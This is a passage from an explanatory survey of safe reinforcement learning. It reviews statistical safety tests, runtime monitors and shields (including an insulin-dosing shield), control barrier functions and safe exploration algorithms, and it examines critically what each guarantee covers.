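where $b$ is the size of the bet. If the candidate's true average is at or above $m$, the bets are fair or unfavourable, so the capital does not grow on average. The probability that it ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is then at most $\alpha$, a result known as Ville's inequality. When the capital does reach $1/\alpha$, the candidate passes.

For example, let $m = 0.1$, $b = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, so the capital has to reach 20. A run with no cost multiplies the capital by 1.05, and 62 such runs in a row are enough to pass. A run with $Y = 0.3$ multiplies it by 0.9.

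The real experiments needed more data because the largest possible value of $X$ was much higher than the cost limit. In a benchmark with a limit of 5, the largest value was about 272, so $m$ was about 0.018. Even a candidate with no recorded costs would have needed about 430 runs to pass the first test, and candidates with costs near the limit need more. When random variation in $X$ is the main obstacle, halving the distance between the candidate's cost and the limit roughly quadruples the data needed.

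Engineers who keep improving a policy will run many tests, and if each carries a 5% risk, the bound on the total risk reaches 100% after 20 tests. Tangri and Calliess instead fix a total failure budget for all future tests and release a share of it each time a candidate replaces the incumbent. The shares are 1/2, 1/6, 1/12, 1/20 and so on, which add up to 1. Part of each share goes to the first test against the new incumbent, and the rest is reserved for later candidates if the first one fails.

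When a candidate passes, its test's share of the budget goes to the next test. This doesn't increase the total risk. If the promoted candidate was safe, its test caused no failure, and if it was unsafe, the failure the budget allows for has already happened. When a candidate fails, Dejavu reuses the recorded runs to test the next one.

The experiments allowed a 7.5% chance that any of the tests would pass an unsafe policy and a 2.5% chance that the first incumbent was unsafe. The theorem therefore limits the probability of ever deploying an unsafe policy to 10%. A policy counts as unsafe only if its expected discounted cost exceeds the limit, so a policy that passes may still have accidents.

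### Three simulated benchmarks

Tangri and Calliess evaluated Dejavu on three tasks, with 20 random seeds for each. The "real" environment in each task was a second simulator, and they deliberately made the training simulator too optimistic. In HalfCheetahVelocity, a two-legged runner is penalised for exceeding 3.21 metres per second. In PointGoal, an agent must reach a target while avoiding hazardous areas, and in the "real" version its actions take effect one step late. In IcyLake, an agent crosses a four-by-four grid while avoiding icy tiles.

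The researchers compared Dejavu with SPiDR, the 2015 safety test, and constrained policy optimization (CPO), a standard constrained algorithm that learned directly in the "real" environment. CPO earned the most reward but often deployed policies that exceeded the cost limit. The other three methods remained safe by the researchers' standard, and Dejavu earned the most reward among them. The 2015 test hardly improved on its first policy. SPiDR used no "real" data for training, but the researchers chose its penalty weight with trial runs in each "real" environment.

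Dejavu used most of the "real" data available to it, averaging 9.57 million steps, or about 9,570 runs, in HalfCheetahVelocity. Twenty seeds are also too few to confirm the 10% limit. Even if none of 20 independent sequences of deployments contained an unsafe policy, the true rate could be as high as 14%.

The cap on the weights casts more serious doubt on the guarantee, because the proof assumes that no weight ever reaches the cap. When one does, the estimated cost is too low, which makes the candidate more likely to pass. To check this, Tangri and Calliess measured the average weight after capping, which would be 1 if the cap had no effect. It was 0.80 in HalfCheetahVelocity, 0.92 in PointGoal and 0.98 in IcyLake.

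According to their formula for the largest possible error, the test could underestimate the candidate's cost by up to 20 if the average weight were 0.80 at every step, while the limit was 5. The actual error was probably far smaller, because a reduced weight matters only at steps that have a cost, but the theorem still doesn't strictly cover these experiments. The evidence that the deployed policies were safe comes from separate evaluations of each policy, with at least 256 runs in the two larger tasks.

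### The need for a safe incumbent and a stable environment

When a robot first enters an unseen building, engineers have no existing policy or data from that building. They could start with a cautious policy, such as one trained with SPiDR, and certify it by running it there. Such direct testing carries risks, and in two of the benchmarks it took 256 runs.

The researchers trained the first policies for these two benchmarks with much stricter cost limits, and chose between two versions by running them in the least favourable "real" conditions. An engineer who doesn't know what the building will be like cannot make that check.

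Starting with a very cautious policy also slows later improvement. If the first policy drives at walking pace and the best one drives three times as fast, the two may assign very different probabilities to the same actions. The engineers would then have to reach the faster policy through a series of small changes, each of which might take hundreds of trips to test.

The building has to stay the same while the runs are collected and after a candidate passes. A delivery robot that makes 100 trips a day would need more than three months to collect 9,570 runs. If the cleaners change the floor wax during that time, the older records will not reflect the new floor. If they change it after a candidate has passed, the bound does not apply to the new floor, and even the incumbent may no longer be safe. Tangri and Calliess acknowledge that many systems change over time and that many run continuously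 without resets, whereas their test requires independent runs that start under the same range of conditions.

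## Checking actions while the policy runs

A policy that passes a test like Dejavu is cleared for one environment, and the result no longer applies if that environment changes, for example when the floor gets a different wax. Engineers can also add a component that runs alongside the policy during deployment. Some of these components detect unfamiliar conditions and switch to a cautious default policy. Others check every action the policy proposes and change the ones that look dangerous.

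### Handing over in unfamiliar conditions

In García and Fernández's algorithm, a teacher takes over in unknown states while the agent learns. Rotman, Schapira and Tamar (2020), in *Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, applied a similar handover to a policy that had finished learning. The policy, Pensieve, chooses the picture quality for each four-second piece of a streamed video. The default that takes over from it is Buffer-Based, a simple rule that chooses the quality based on how much video the player has stored. The score rewards high quality and subtracts penalties for pauses and for changes in quality. A bad decision freezes a video but hurts nobody, so "safety" here means protection against very low scores.

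The researchers compared three warning signals. Novelty detection uses only the network conditions. During training, a standard algorithm draws a boundary around most of the recorded sequences of download speeds. When the policy runs, any sequence outside the boundary counts as unfamiliar, and three unfamiliar sequences in a row trigger the handover.

The other two signals measure disagreement among five neural networks that learned from the same data but started from different random values. One signal is how much the action probabilities of five complete policies differ. The other uses five networks that all estimate the future reward of a single policy. Suppose they estimate 4, 5, 5, 6 and 12. The program discards the two estimates furthest from the average, 12 and 4, and adds up the distances of the other three from their own average, which gives about 1.3. The program hands over control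 when this number varies too much over five steps, several times in a row, so a large but constant disagreement does not trigger a handover.

Rotman and colleagues used six sets of network conditions, two recorded on mobile networks in Norway and Belgium and four generated artificially. When Pensieve trained and ran on the same set, it beat Buffer-Based every time. When it ran on a different set from the one it trained on, it usually did worse than Buffer-Based, and sometimes worse than choosing the quality at random.

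To compare the signals fairly, the researchers set the thresholds so that all three versions scored equally well in familiar conditions. That score lay between those of Buffer-Based and plain Pensieve, because the detectors sometimes handed control to Buffer-Based unnecessarily. Across the 30 combinations of different training and test sets, each signal improved Pensieve's worst, average and median scores. Novelty detection gave the highest worst-case and average scores. Disagreement about future reward gave the highest single score, since it let Pensieve continue in some unfamiliar conditions where it still worked well.

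Disagreement among policies was the weakest signal, scoring below random choices on average. The researchers suspect that the five policies had learned different but equally good behaviors. If so, they would disagree even in familiar conditions, so the threshold would have to be high and the monitor would miss real problems.

Choosing a threshold is also hard for a robot. Suppose a detector on the delivery robot wrongly flags 10% of familiar readings, independently of one another. If a single flag triggers a handover, the robot hands over about once a second. If it takes three flags in a row, the robot hands over about once every two minutes, but a real alarm comes at least 0.2 seconds after the first flag, by which time the robot has travelled another 30 centimetres.

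A handover also needs a default that works in the new conditions. Buffer-Based was a good default because it had performed well on many kinds of network. Driving slowly may be a reasonable default for the delivery robot on a wet floor, but it doesn't help if the robot cannot see a glass door.

### Shields based on logic

A shield checks individual actions, so it can leave the policy in control most of the time. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, a 2018 paper by Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues, describes how to build one from formal logic. Engineers write down a safety rule and a simplified model of how the environment can respond to each action. Before the policy runs, a program uses these to work out which actions are safe in each state.

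Suppose the delivery robot moves along a row of cells that ends at a staircase. It moves zero, one or two cells per step, and its speed can change by at most one between steps. The program would work as follows.

1. It marks every state in which the robot is on the stairs as unsafe.
2. It forbids every action that could lead to an unsafe state.
3. If a state has no permitted action left, it marks that state as unsafe too.
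4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes.

If the robot enters the last cell before the stairs at speed two, it can only slow to one, so it falls on the next step. The program therefore marks that state as unsafe, and the shield forbids a two-cell move when exactly two free cells remain. Kenton and colleagues' blocker, which learned to recognise only the action just before a catastrophe, would have reacted too late.

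If the model includes everything the real environment can do, the policy can never break the rule, however badly it has learned. But suppose a wet floor sometimes prevents the robot from slowing down, and the model omits this. A robot that arrives two cells from the stairs at a speed of two then tries to move one cell, as the shield allows, but slides two cells and falls down the stairs. Kwon and colleagues point out that this reliance on logic or known dynamics limits shields in systems that engineers only partly understand, such as a patient's metabolism.

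### A shield that predicts glucose

In Kwon and colleagues' diabetes study, seven of eight algorithms kept glucose in range less often on new patients. The study also tested a shield that learns its model from data. Every five minutes, the policy assigns a probability to each combination of insulin dose and carbohydrate amount. The shield's response depends on the current glucose level.

- Below 60 mg/dL, it strongly favours emergency carbohydrate and discourages all insulin. This rule uses no forecast.
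- Between 60 and 80 mg/dL, it switches the forecast off and largely relies on the policy.
- At 80 mg/dL or above, it takes the policy's most probable insulin doses, pairs each with every possible amount of carbohydrate, and predicts the glucose that would follow. It penalises a combination if the predicted glucose drops below 80 at any point, or rises above an upper threshold set below 180.

A further fixed rule discourages large doses while glucose is between 70 and 180 mg/dL.

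The researchers switched off the forecast when glucose was between 60 and 80 mg/dL because small amounts of noise in that range made the shield recommend carbohydrate repeatedly. The simulator blocks insulin only below 70 mg/dL. Between 70 and 80, the policy can therefore give a small dose without any check of the predicted glucose level, even though the patient is already close to the limit.

The forecasts come from a neural network that adjusts to the patient. It contains several patterns of how glucose might change and combines them using weights calculated from the patient's recent data. Suppose glucose falls by 20 mg/dL after a dose in one pattern and by 60 in another. If the patient's glucose recently fell by 30, weights of 0.75 and 0.25 reproduce that fall, and the network uses the same weights for its next forecast. The weights change from patient to patient, but the network does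 not need retraining.

The shield helped most in patients with type 2 diabetes who used an insulin pump. It raised time in range by 14.15 percentage points for PPO-Lag, to about 93%, and by 13.54 points for CPO, to about 95%. (The paper's appendix implies slightly smaller gains, of 13.57 and 12.89 points.) In type 1 diabetes, six of the eight algorithms gained between 3 and 8 points, while CUP and PCPO lost less than a point.

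A shield built for comparison uses fixed rules like those in commercial insulin pumps. For example, it blocks insulin when glucose is below 100 mg/dL and falling. The results below are for CPO in patients with type 1 diabetes.

| | No shield | Fixed rules | Predictive shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in range (%) | 81.73 | 82.73 | 86.92 |
| Low-glucose events (%) | 12.43 | 1.83 | 5.52 |
| High-glucose events (%) | 0.34 | 7.11 | 0.17 |
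| Risk index | 4.82 | 6.00 | 3.23 |

The predictive shield had the best balance overall, but it allowed three times as many low-glucose events as the fixed rules. Low glucose is more dangerous than high glucose, so a doctor might not agree that the predictive shield is safer. The fixed rules caused many high readings by withholding insulin. They also tended to make glucose swing, because a large correction dose led to low glucose and the emergency carbohydrate then pushed it up again.

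### When the shield helps little

The predictive shield could not make up for a badly trained policy. With it, PCPO still kept glucose in range only 35% to 45% of the time, and in some of these cases the fixed rules did better. This is because the shield only adjusts the policy's own action probabilities. It subtracts 5, 10 or 15 from the log probability of each action it flags as unsafe, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. A penalty of 5 divides the action's weight by about 148.

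Suppose the policy gives an unsafe dose a probability of 90% and a safe one 10%. A penalty of 5 lowers the unsafe dose's probability to about 6%. If the unsafe dose started at 99.9%, the same penalty would lower it only to 87%, while a penalty of 10 would lower it to about 4%. Kwon and colleagues chose one of the three penalties for each algorithm based on performance on separate validation data.

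In type 2 patients without a pump, the shield made glucose more variable under PPO-Lag, RCPO and TRPO-Lag. The coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) rose by between 4.4 and 5.5 percentage points. Time in range rose by less than one percentage point for RCPO and TRPO-Lag. The researchers think the extra variation comes from emergency carbohydrate, which makes glucose rise suddenly, and they consider it worth accepting to prevent severe low glucose. But they cite clinical evidence that variation adds to the risk of complications regardless of time in range.

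Low glucose also remained common in this group. TRPO-Lag's rate of low-glucose events fell from about 21% to 14%, which is still hardly safe.

### What the theorem covers

Kwon and colleagues support the shield with a theorem about low glucose. Let $G_\tau$ be the patient's true glucose at time $\tau$ after an action, and $\hat{G}_\tau$ the forecast. The theorem assumes that, for any action, the forecast is rarely too high by more than a margin $\varepsilon$ at any time in the forecast period:

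$$\Pr\left(\max_\tau\,(\hat{G}_\tau - G_\tau) \le \varepsilon\right) \ge 1 - \alpha.$$

If the shield permits only actions whose forecast stays at or above $70 + \varepsilon$, then true glucose stays at or above 70 with probability at least $1 - \alpha$. For example, when $\varepsilon = 10$, if the forecast never falls below 80 and is never more than 10 too high, the true level cannot be below 70.

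With a margin of 10 mg/dL and an error rate of 5%, each permitted action has at least a 95% chance of keeping glucose above the limit for the forecast period. This bound covers only a single decision. Over several decisions the error rates add up (the union bound), as they do for repeated safety tests. After 100 decisions the total is 500%, which is useless as a bound, and a policy that acts every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day. Limiting the risk for a whole day to 5% in this way would require an error rate of about 1 in 5,800 per decision.

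The true daily risk may be much lower than the sum, although the theorem does not establish a lower figure. Successive forecasts cover overlapping periods, so one episode of low glucose can account for many errors, and an error does no harm when glucose is far from the limit.

The way the shield selects actions can also weaken the bound. Suppose that 20 candidate actions would all take glucose below 70, and that each forecast has a 5% chance of being too high by more than 10. If the errors are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one action looks safe. The shield penalises only the actions that look unsafe, so the policy will probably choose one with a misleading forecast. In practice, errors for the same patient are likely to be similar across actions, which makes the effect smaller.

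The theorem still holds under this selection if the forecasts are 95% reliable for every action in every situation the patient can be in. Each action then carries a risk of at most 5%, however the shield chooses it. But a test on recorded data measures only the forecasts' average reliability across many situations. Forecasts that are 95% reliable on average can still be wrong most of the time in the few situations where an unsafe action looks safe.

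Penalties weaken the bound further, because the theorem covers only permitted actions and the policy can still take a penalised one. In the example where an unsafe dose keeps a 6% probability, the guaranteed chance of staying above 70 drops from 95% to about 90%. The shield also forecasts outcomes only for the policy's few most probable insulin doses. If it penalises all of these, probability shifts to unchecked doses, which only the fixed rules can block.

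The assumption about forecast errors is doubtful for some patients. The researchers set the margin at about twice the network's typical error of 4.42 mg/dL, measured on further simulated days. In another test on unseen data from nine groups of patients, the average error was above 10 mg/dL in five groups, and about 30 mg/dL in children with type 1 diabetes. These averages include forecasts that were too low, which do not violate the assumption. However, the theorem depends on the largest overestimate in each forecast, and the children's average error, about three times the margin, makes a 5% error rate hard to believe.

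### Adapting the model to hidden parameters

The weights in the glucose forecast are meant to account for traits that no sensor measures. In 2025, Kwon, Feng and colleagues described an adaptive shield that applies this idea to other hidden parameters, such as a robot's mass or the friction of a floor. The shield infers the parameters from recent movements, predicts how close each action would bring the robot to an obstacle, and uses these predictions to restrict the robot's actions. It also sets its safety margin from its past prediction errors, a technique called conformal prediction. For example, if 95% of its recent predictions were off by less than 20 centimetres, it might keep the robot 20 centimetres further from obstacles.

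This suits a delivery robot that moves from a dry floor to a slightly slippery one, because its wheels begin to slip a little before anything goes wrong. It works less well for sudden changes. A robot that has driven only on dry tiles has no data about the wet patch at the top of the stairs, and its past errors on dry tiles would suggest a narrow margin. Kwon and colleagues note that the formal guarantees of conformal shields often do not hold when the environment's dynamics change.

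The diabetes study also measured how much adapting to each patient improved the forecasts. Compared with using the average weights for the patient's type of diabetes, using the patient's own weights reduced forecast errors by between 1% and 10%, depending on the group. In children with type 1 diabetes, the error fell only from about 31 to 30 mg/dL.

### Control barrier functions

Robot engineers often check actions with a control barrier function. This is a function $h(x)$ of the robot's state that is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the boundary of the safe region. In its simplest form, the check is one inequality:

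$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -k\,h(x),$$

where $k$ is a positive constant. The margin may shrink, but only at a rate proportional to what is left of it, so it never becomes negative. If the policy's command satisfies the inequality, the filter passes it on. If not, the filter replaces it with the closest command that does.

For a robot heading towards a staircase, $h$ can be the distance $D$ to the edge. The distance shrinks at the robot's speed $v$, so the inequality becomes $v \le kD$. With $k = 2$ per second, the delivery robot may drive at its usual 1.5 metres per second until it is 0.75 metres from the edge, and then must slow down gradually.

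This would work if the robot could change its speed instantly, but it can only decelerate at 1 metre per second squared, so it needs 1.125 metres to stop. Every command satisfies the inequality until the robot is 0.75 metres from the edge, so the filter only begins to intervene there. By then the robot cannot stop in time, and it goes over the edge at about 0.87 metres per second.

A better barrier function subtracts the stopping distance:

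$$h = D - \frac{v^2}{2b},$$

where $b$ is the deceleration the brakes can provide. At 1.5 metres per second and 1.5 metres from the edge, $h$ is 0.375, and the inequality requires the robot to brake at half strength. When $h$ reaches zero it requires full braking, which the brakes can deliver.

The filter now depends on the value of $b$. If the floor is slippery and the real deceleration is only half of $b$, a robot at the filter's limit, 1.125 metres from the edge, still goes over at about 1.06 metres per second. The filter calculates a margin of zero, but the robot needs more than a metre of extra room to stop.

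### Checking that the robot can still stop

*SAFTER* (Cinun and Hu, 2026) extends this check to a four-legged robot among obstacles, a Unitree Go2 that measures its surroundings with 120 laser beams. Ten times a second, a policy proposes a forward speed, a sideways speed and a turning rate, and a separate controller moves the legs.

Before the robot carries out the command, the filter runs a recoverability check, which predicts what would happen if the robot began to stop. It calculates the robot's position at 20 moments over the next four seconds and, at each one, its clearance from each of the 120 measured points, for a total of 2,400 clearances. The check also requires the robot to end the manoeuvre almost at rest, with extra room around it.

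An ordinary filter would have to satisfy thousands of inequalities at once. SAFTER combines all the margins $c_1, \dots, c_N$ into a single number, a smooth version of their minimum:

$$-\frac{1}{\kappa}\log\left(e^{-\kappa c_1} + \dots + e^{-\kappa c_N}\right).$$

For margins of 0.30 and 0.32 and $\kappa = 50$, the result is about 0.294. The result is always below the smallest margin, so a positive result means every margin is positive. The filter then needs only one inequality, and a formula gives the smallest correction that satisfies it. For a single robot, a check took about 2.5 milliseconds, compared with 30.5 when the researchers kept the inequalities separate.

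The filter also operates during training. The policy proposes a command, the filter corrects it, and the learning algorithm evaluates the corrected command. To improve the policy, the algorithm needs the derivative of the corrected command with respect to the proposal, which measures how a small change in one affects the other. Suppose the filter limits the forward speed to 0.5 metres per second because of an obstacle ahead. Raising the proposed speed from 1.0 to 1.1 then has no effect on the corrected command, but changing the proposed sideways speed does. SAFTER computes this derivative exactly, so the policy can learn to steer around the obstacle instead of proposing commands that the filter has to correct.

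### SAFTER's results

Cinun and Hu trained policies on five simulated maps with round obstacles, then froze them and tested them on three new maps, with 500 runs on each. The low-shift map has more obstacles and swaps the start and goal regions. The medium-shift map has narrower passages. The high-shift map has even narrower passages, obstacles of other sizes and a square obstacle. Cinun and Hu also tested five of the methods on a physical Go2 in two layouts, with 30 trials in each. The figures are success rates in per cent.

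| Method | Low shift | Medium shift | High shift | Real map 1 | Real map 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 34.2 | 20.8 | 17.4 | 10.0 | 0.0 |
| SEA-Nav | 93.8 | 50.6 | 0.0 | 56.7 | 13.3 |
| CBF-RL | 61.2 | 46.2 | 31.0 | 63.3 | 0.0 |
| Filter for current clearance only | 69.0 | 48.4 | 33.8 | 56.7 | 16.7 |
| Recoverability check with a numerical solver | 99.4 | 75.0 | 67.4 | not tested | not tested |
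| SAFTER | 98.8 | 88.6 | 61.4 | 73.3 | 76.7 |

SAFTER outperformed two earlier robot navigation methods, by up to 61.4 points over SEA-Nav (on the high-shift map) and up to 42.4 points over CBF-RL (on the medium-shift map). The method with a numerical solver uses the same recoverability check as SAFTER and did better than it on the high-shift map. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from checking whether the robot can still stop, rather than from SAFTER's formula.

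On the first real map, SAFTER succeeded in 22 of 30 trials and CBF-RL in 19, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On the second, SAFTER succeeded in 23 of 30, while the best rival succeeded in five. The researchers report only successes for the real trials, so it is unclear how many of SAFTER's 15 failures ended in a collision and how many in a harmless stop.

The simulation results do separate timeouts from unsafe failures. On the new maps, every unsuccessful SAFTER run ended in a collision, a fall or contact with the boundary wall, and none timed out. These failures made up 38.6% of runs on the high-shift map, which is worrying for a safety filter.

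The researchers then replaced part of the filter's derivative during training with a crude approximation, which treats every change in the proposed command as if it passed through the correction unaltered. Success on the high-shift map fell from 61.4% to 6.2%, even though the filter worked exactly as before when the policy ran. Correcting commands on the spot could not make up for a policy that had learned to rely on the filter in the wrong way.

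By default, training also includes a small penalty each time the filter corrects a command, to encourage the policy to propose safe commands itself. Without this penalty, SAFTER's failure rate, the measure that matters for safety, was lower on all three maps. On the high-shift map, failures fell to 20.6% and success rose to 76.2%. On the low-shift map, failures fell from 1.2% to 0.2%, but success also fell slightly, to 95.6%, because some runs timed out.

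### The check has to hold in the new environment too

Cinun and Hu's proof that the filter keeps the robot safe applies only to a simplified model, in which the command updates continuously, every laser point stays fixed during each check, and a safe command exists whenever one is needed. The real filter updates the command ten times a second. The proof does not cover moving obstacles, hidden objects, sensor noise or errors in the leg controller.

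The model's stopping manoeuvre also assumes an optimistic level of grip. In the model, the robot's speed falls by a factor of $e^{8}$, or about 3,000, in one second, so a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second would travel only 19 centimetres before it stopped. The filter requires extra room at the end, which absorbs some error, but its calculation does not change when the floor becomes slippery. The training and test maps differ in the layout of obstacles but not in grip, so the simulated results do not show how well the filter works when grip changes.

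Every method in this section can fail if its input or model misses a change in the environment. A novelty detector can recognise only changes that alter its input, a logical shield needs a model that includes the new transitions, and a barrier function needs the right deceleration. If the laser misses a glass door, the detector has nothing unusual to flag, and SAFTER has no point from which to calculate a clearance. For a patient, Kwon and colleagues give an unannounced meal or a period of acute stress as the equivalent. The glucose forecast can then be wrong just when the policy needs correcting, because the shield and the policy rely on the same incomplete data.

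## Learning safely in a new environment

An agent that keeps learning in a new environment can correct errors that a frozen policy and its shield would repeat, but it needs to explore safely while it learns.

The central difficulty is that the agent must know whether an action is safe before trying it. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, call the task "hopeless" unless the agent starts in a safe location. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that nobody can certify any policy as safe without assumptions about the unknown dynamics. Every guarantee therefore depends on something engineers know or assume in advance, and even then the guarantees are usually probabilistic. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) calls learning complex skills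 without any failures "likely impossible" and aims only to limit the probability of failure.

### Being able to return

Many exploration methods assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, a property called ergodicity. Under this assumption the agent can eventually undo every mistake. It is false for a helicopter that can crash, as Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, explain. They turn the missing property into a safety requirement. If someone recalled the agent at a random moment, it would have to be able to get home with at least a chosen probability $\delta$:

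$$\max_{\pi_r}\ \Pr\left(\text{the agent gets home from } S_T \text{ by following } \pi_r\right) \ge \delta.$$

Here $S_T$ is the state at the moment of recall and $\pi_r$ is a policy for returning. The prior knowledge is a belief that assigns a probability to each environment the agent might be in. The probability in the formula averages over both this belief and chance events.

Moldovan and Abbeel use small counter-examples to show why simpler definitions fail. Labeling each place as safe or unsafe is not enough, because safety also depends on how often the agent goes there. If the delivery robot has a 2% chance of sliding off an icy ramp at each crossing, it has an 82% chance of surviving ten crossings but only a 13% chance of surviving a hundred. With $\delta = 0.8$, ten crossings are acceptable but a hundred are not.

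A safe way back must exist, and the robot must also be able to identify it. Suppose a basement has two exits, one of which leads to an open lift shaft, and the robot can't tell which. A safe exit exists, but any plan to leave has a 50% chance of ending in the shaft.

The agent also cannot plan safely with an average of the possible environments. Suppose a robot's only door home either always opens when pushed or never opens, with equal probability. In the average model, each push succeeds half the time, so ten pushes almost certainly open the door. But the robot actually has a 50% chance of being locked out forever.

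Finding out whether a policy that meets the requirement exists is NP-hard in general. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore use a stricter condition that a computer can check quickly. They plan with the average transition probabilities $\bar P$ but add a negative correction at each step,

$$\sigma(s,a) = \sum_{s'} \mathbb{E}\left[\min\left(0,\ P(s'|s,a) - \bar P(s'|s,a)\right)\right],$$

which grows in size with the uncertainty about that step. Suppose the robot is one step from home, and its chance of slipping irrecoverably is either 0 or 0.2, with equal probability. It gets home with an average probability of 0.9. The correction is −0.1, so the algorithm counts the probability as only 0.8. It first calculates such a lower bound for every state, then looks for the most informative exploration policy that satisfies the requirement under these bounds. After every action it updates the belief and plans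 again. In the experiments this was fast enough for grids of up to 50 by 100 cells.

The method depends on the robot using what it observes in one place to update its beliefs about others. If it treats each floor tile as unrelated to the next, it learns nothing about a tile until it is standing on it. The requirement also covers only failures that prevent the robot from returning, so a robot that runs into someone and then drives home still satisfies it.

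### A safe set that grows

SafeMDP, an algorithm by Turchetta and colleagues, starts from a small set of states that engineers know to be safe and explicitly assumes that safety changes gradually from one state to the next. Unlike the teacher algorithm of García and Fernández, it needs no backup policy.

Each state has a safety value that the agent can measure with some noise, and the value must stay at or above a threshold $h$. The Lipschitz constant $L$ is the most that the value can change per unit of distance. If $l(s')$ is a lower bound on the value at a known state $s'$, then a new state $s$ at distance $d(s,s')$ is safe whenever

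$$l(s') - L\,d(s,s') \ge h.$$

Suppose the delivery robot explores a straight corridor in one-metre steps, and the safety value is the floor's grip. The robot needs a grip of at least 0.3, the grip changes by at most 0.1 per metre, and each measurement is accurate to within 0.05.

| Robot's position | Measured grip | Lower bound | Floor certified up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 0.80 | 0.75 | 4.5 m |
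| 4 m | 0.55 | 0.50 | 6.0 m |
| 6 m | 0.43 | 0.38 | 6.8 m |

At 6 metres the robot cannot certify the next position. If it measures the grip there four times, the error roughly halves to 0.025 and the lower bound rises to 0.405. This certifies the floor up to 7.05 metres, so the robot can take one more step.

SafeMDP calculates its lower bounds with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an estimate and a margin of error for every state, including those the agent has not visited. It also requires that the agent can reach each new state and return from it through safe states. The agent goes to the state with the greatest uncertainty among those where a measurement might enlarge the safe set. Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the agent explores everything it can reach safely, up to a chosen accuracy, and never enters an unsafe state.

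The proof depends on $L$ being correct. If spilled water lowers the grip at 5 metres to 0.2, the rule still certifies that position from the measurement at 4 metres, and the robot slips. Engineers could allow for spills by setting $L$ to 0.8 per metre, but the first measurement would then certify only 56 centimetres, so the robot would never move.

The robot also cannot certify the floor beyond an unsafe stretch, such as a large puddle, from the near side, even if that floor is safe. SafeMDP assumes that the agent knows where each action leads and is uncertain only about which states are safe, but a slippery floor can change both.

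Gaussian processes are slow with large amounts of data because the time for an update grows with the cube of the number of measurements. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) replaces the Gaussian process with a weighted average of nearby measurements. Its algorithm, CoLSafe-MDP, stores running totals for each state, and a new measurement changes only the totals within a fixed distance $\lambda$, so the time per update stays constant.

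This saving makes the method more cautious. Averaging over neighbours can introduce an error of up to $L\lambda$ that more data cannot remove. In the corridor, with $\lambda$ at 1 metre, the error can reach 0.1. If a robot at 6 metres got an average of 0.43, its lower bound would be at most 0.33, and it could not certify the next step however many measurements it took.

Murali and colleagues tested the algorithm on Martian terrain data, where a simulated rover had to avoid slopes steeper than 29 degrees. Exploration took 0.79 seconds of computing time, compared with 10.73 for an older method that uses Gaussian processes. The new algorithm caused no violations, compared with one for the older method. The paper also reports 1,979 certified safe states for the new algorithm and 674 for the older one. But the terrain is a 40-by-40 grid with only 1,600 cells, about a sixth of them unsafe, so 1,979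 cannot be a count of distinct safe cells. The claim of nearly three times as many safe states therefore needs an explanation, though the speed advantage doesn't depend on this count. Like SafeMDP, the algorithm requires a finite set of states and known transitions.

### A cautious policy to fall back on

Listing safe states is impractical for a robot with dozens of continuous sensor readings. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) instead starts from a safe but slow policy, called a policy prior. Engineers could train one in simulation with a method such as SPiDR, or from recorded data. The paper's algorithm, SOOPER, explores with a second policy and switches back to the prior before total safety penalties exceed the allowed limit.

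1. The exploring policy proposes an action.
2. The program adds the cost so far in the run to a pessimistic prediction of the cost of taking this action and then following the prior.
3. If the total is below the budget $d$, the agent takes the action. Otherwise the prior chooses the action.
4. After the run, the program uses the new data to improve a learned model of the environment.
5. It then trains the exploring policy in the learned model and begins the next run.

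With $c_{<t}$ for the discounted cost so far and $Q$ for the pessimistic prediction, the test in step 3 is

$$c_{<t} + \gamma^t Q(s_t,a_t) < d.$$

Suppose the budget is 1, the cost so far is 0.3, and the predicted discounted cost for a shortcut is 0.5. The total is 0.8, so the robot may take the shortcut. If the cost so far were 0.6, the total would be 1.1 and the robot would switch to the prior. The robot always keeps enough of its budget to finish the trip cautiously.

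The prediction is pessimistic because the program adds a penalty wherever the learned model is uncertain. As data accumulate, the penalty shrinks and the robot can explore further before the prior policy intervenes. Training runs in the learned model end when the prior would take over, and the exploring policy receives a cautious estimate of the reward the prior would have earned from there. The exploring policy therefore learns to avoid triggering the prior when another safe route earns more. A bonus for visiting uncertain states encourages it to collect useful data.

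Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within budget in every run. They also prove that the average shortfall in return relative to the best safe policy approaches zero as the number of runs grows. The proof assumes that the environment changes smoothly, with known limits, that its noise is Gaussian, that the truth lies within the model's margins of error, and that the prior policy is safe in every environment the engineers consider possible. Falling back on the prior policy doesn't help if it is unsafe in the new building.

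The theorem also requires a large penalty on uncertainty. For a system with four state variables, $\gamma = 0.99$, costs of at most 1, noise of 0.1 and the other constants equal to 1, the formula gives a penalty weight of 2,970. A model uncertainty of 0.001 would then add about 3 to the predicted cost of every step. In the experiments, SOOPER measured uncertainty by how much several neural networks disagreed. The guarantee applies to this version only if the disagreement is large enough to cover the networks' real errors.

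The researchers trained priors in simulators with altered dynamics, then let the agent continue learning in five simulated tasks. SOOPER stayed within budget throughout learning in all five. In each task, it earned at least about as much reward as the other methods that stayed within budget. It also stayed within budget in a pole-balancing task with camera images.

On a physical remote-controlled race car, the agent had to reach a goal behind three tyres. It started with a prior from a simulator and learned from its own driving. Across five random seeds, it ended up earning roughly twice as much reward as the prior, and the measured costs met the constraint throughout. This is direct evidence that an agent can continue learning safely when it moves from a simulator to a real machine. However, the researchers reset the car after each run. The constraint also limits the average cost of a run,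 so the result does not rule out individual collisions.

Vignola and colleagues' algorithm draws several possible models of the environment and requires the policy to stay within a slightly reduced budget in each one, rather than penalising uncertainty. Each run must also collect a minimum amount of information, so the agent explores more only when it would learn too little from its ordinary behaviour. In two simulated tasks, this kept the agent within budget, while a version that checked only the average model did not.

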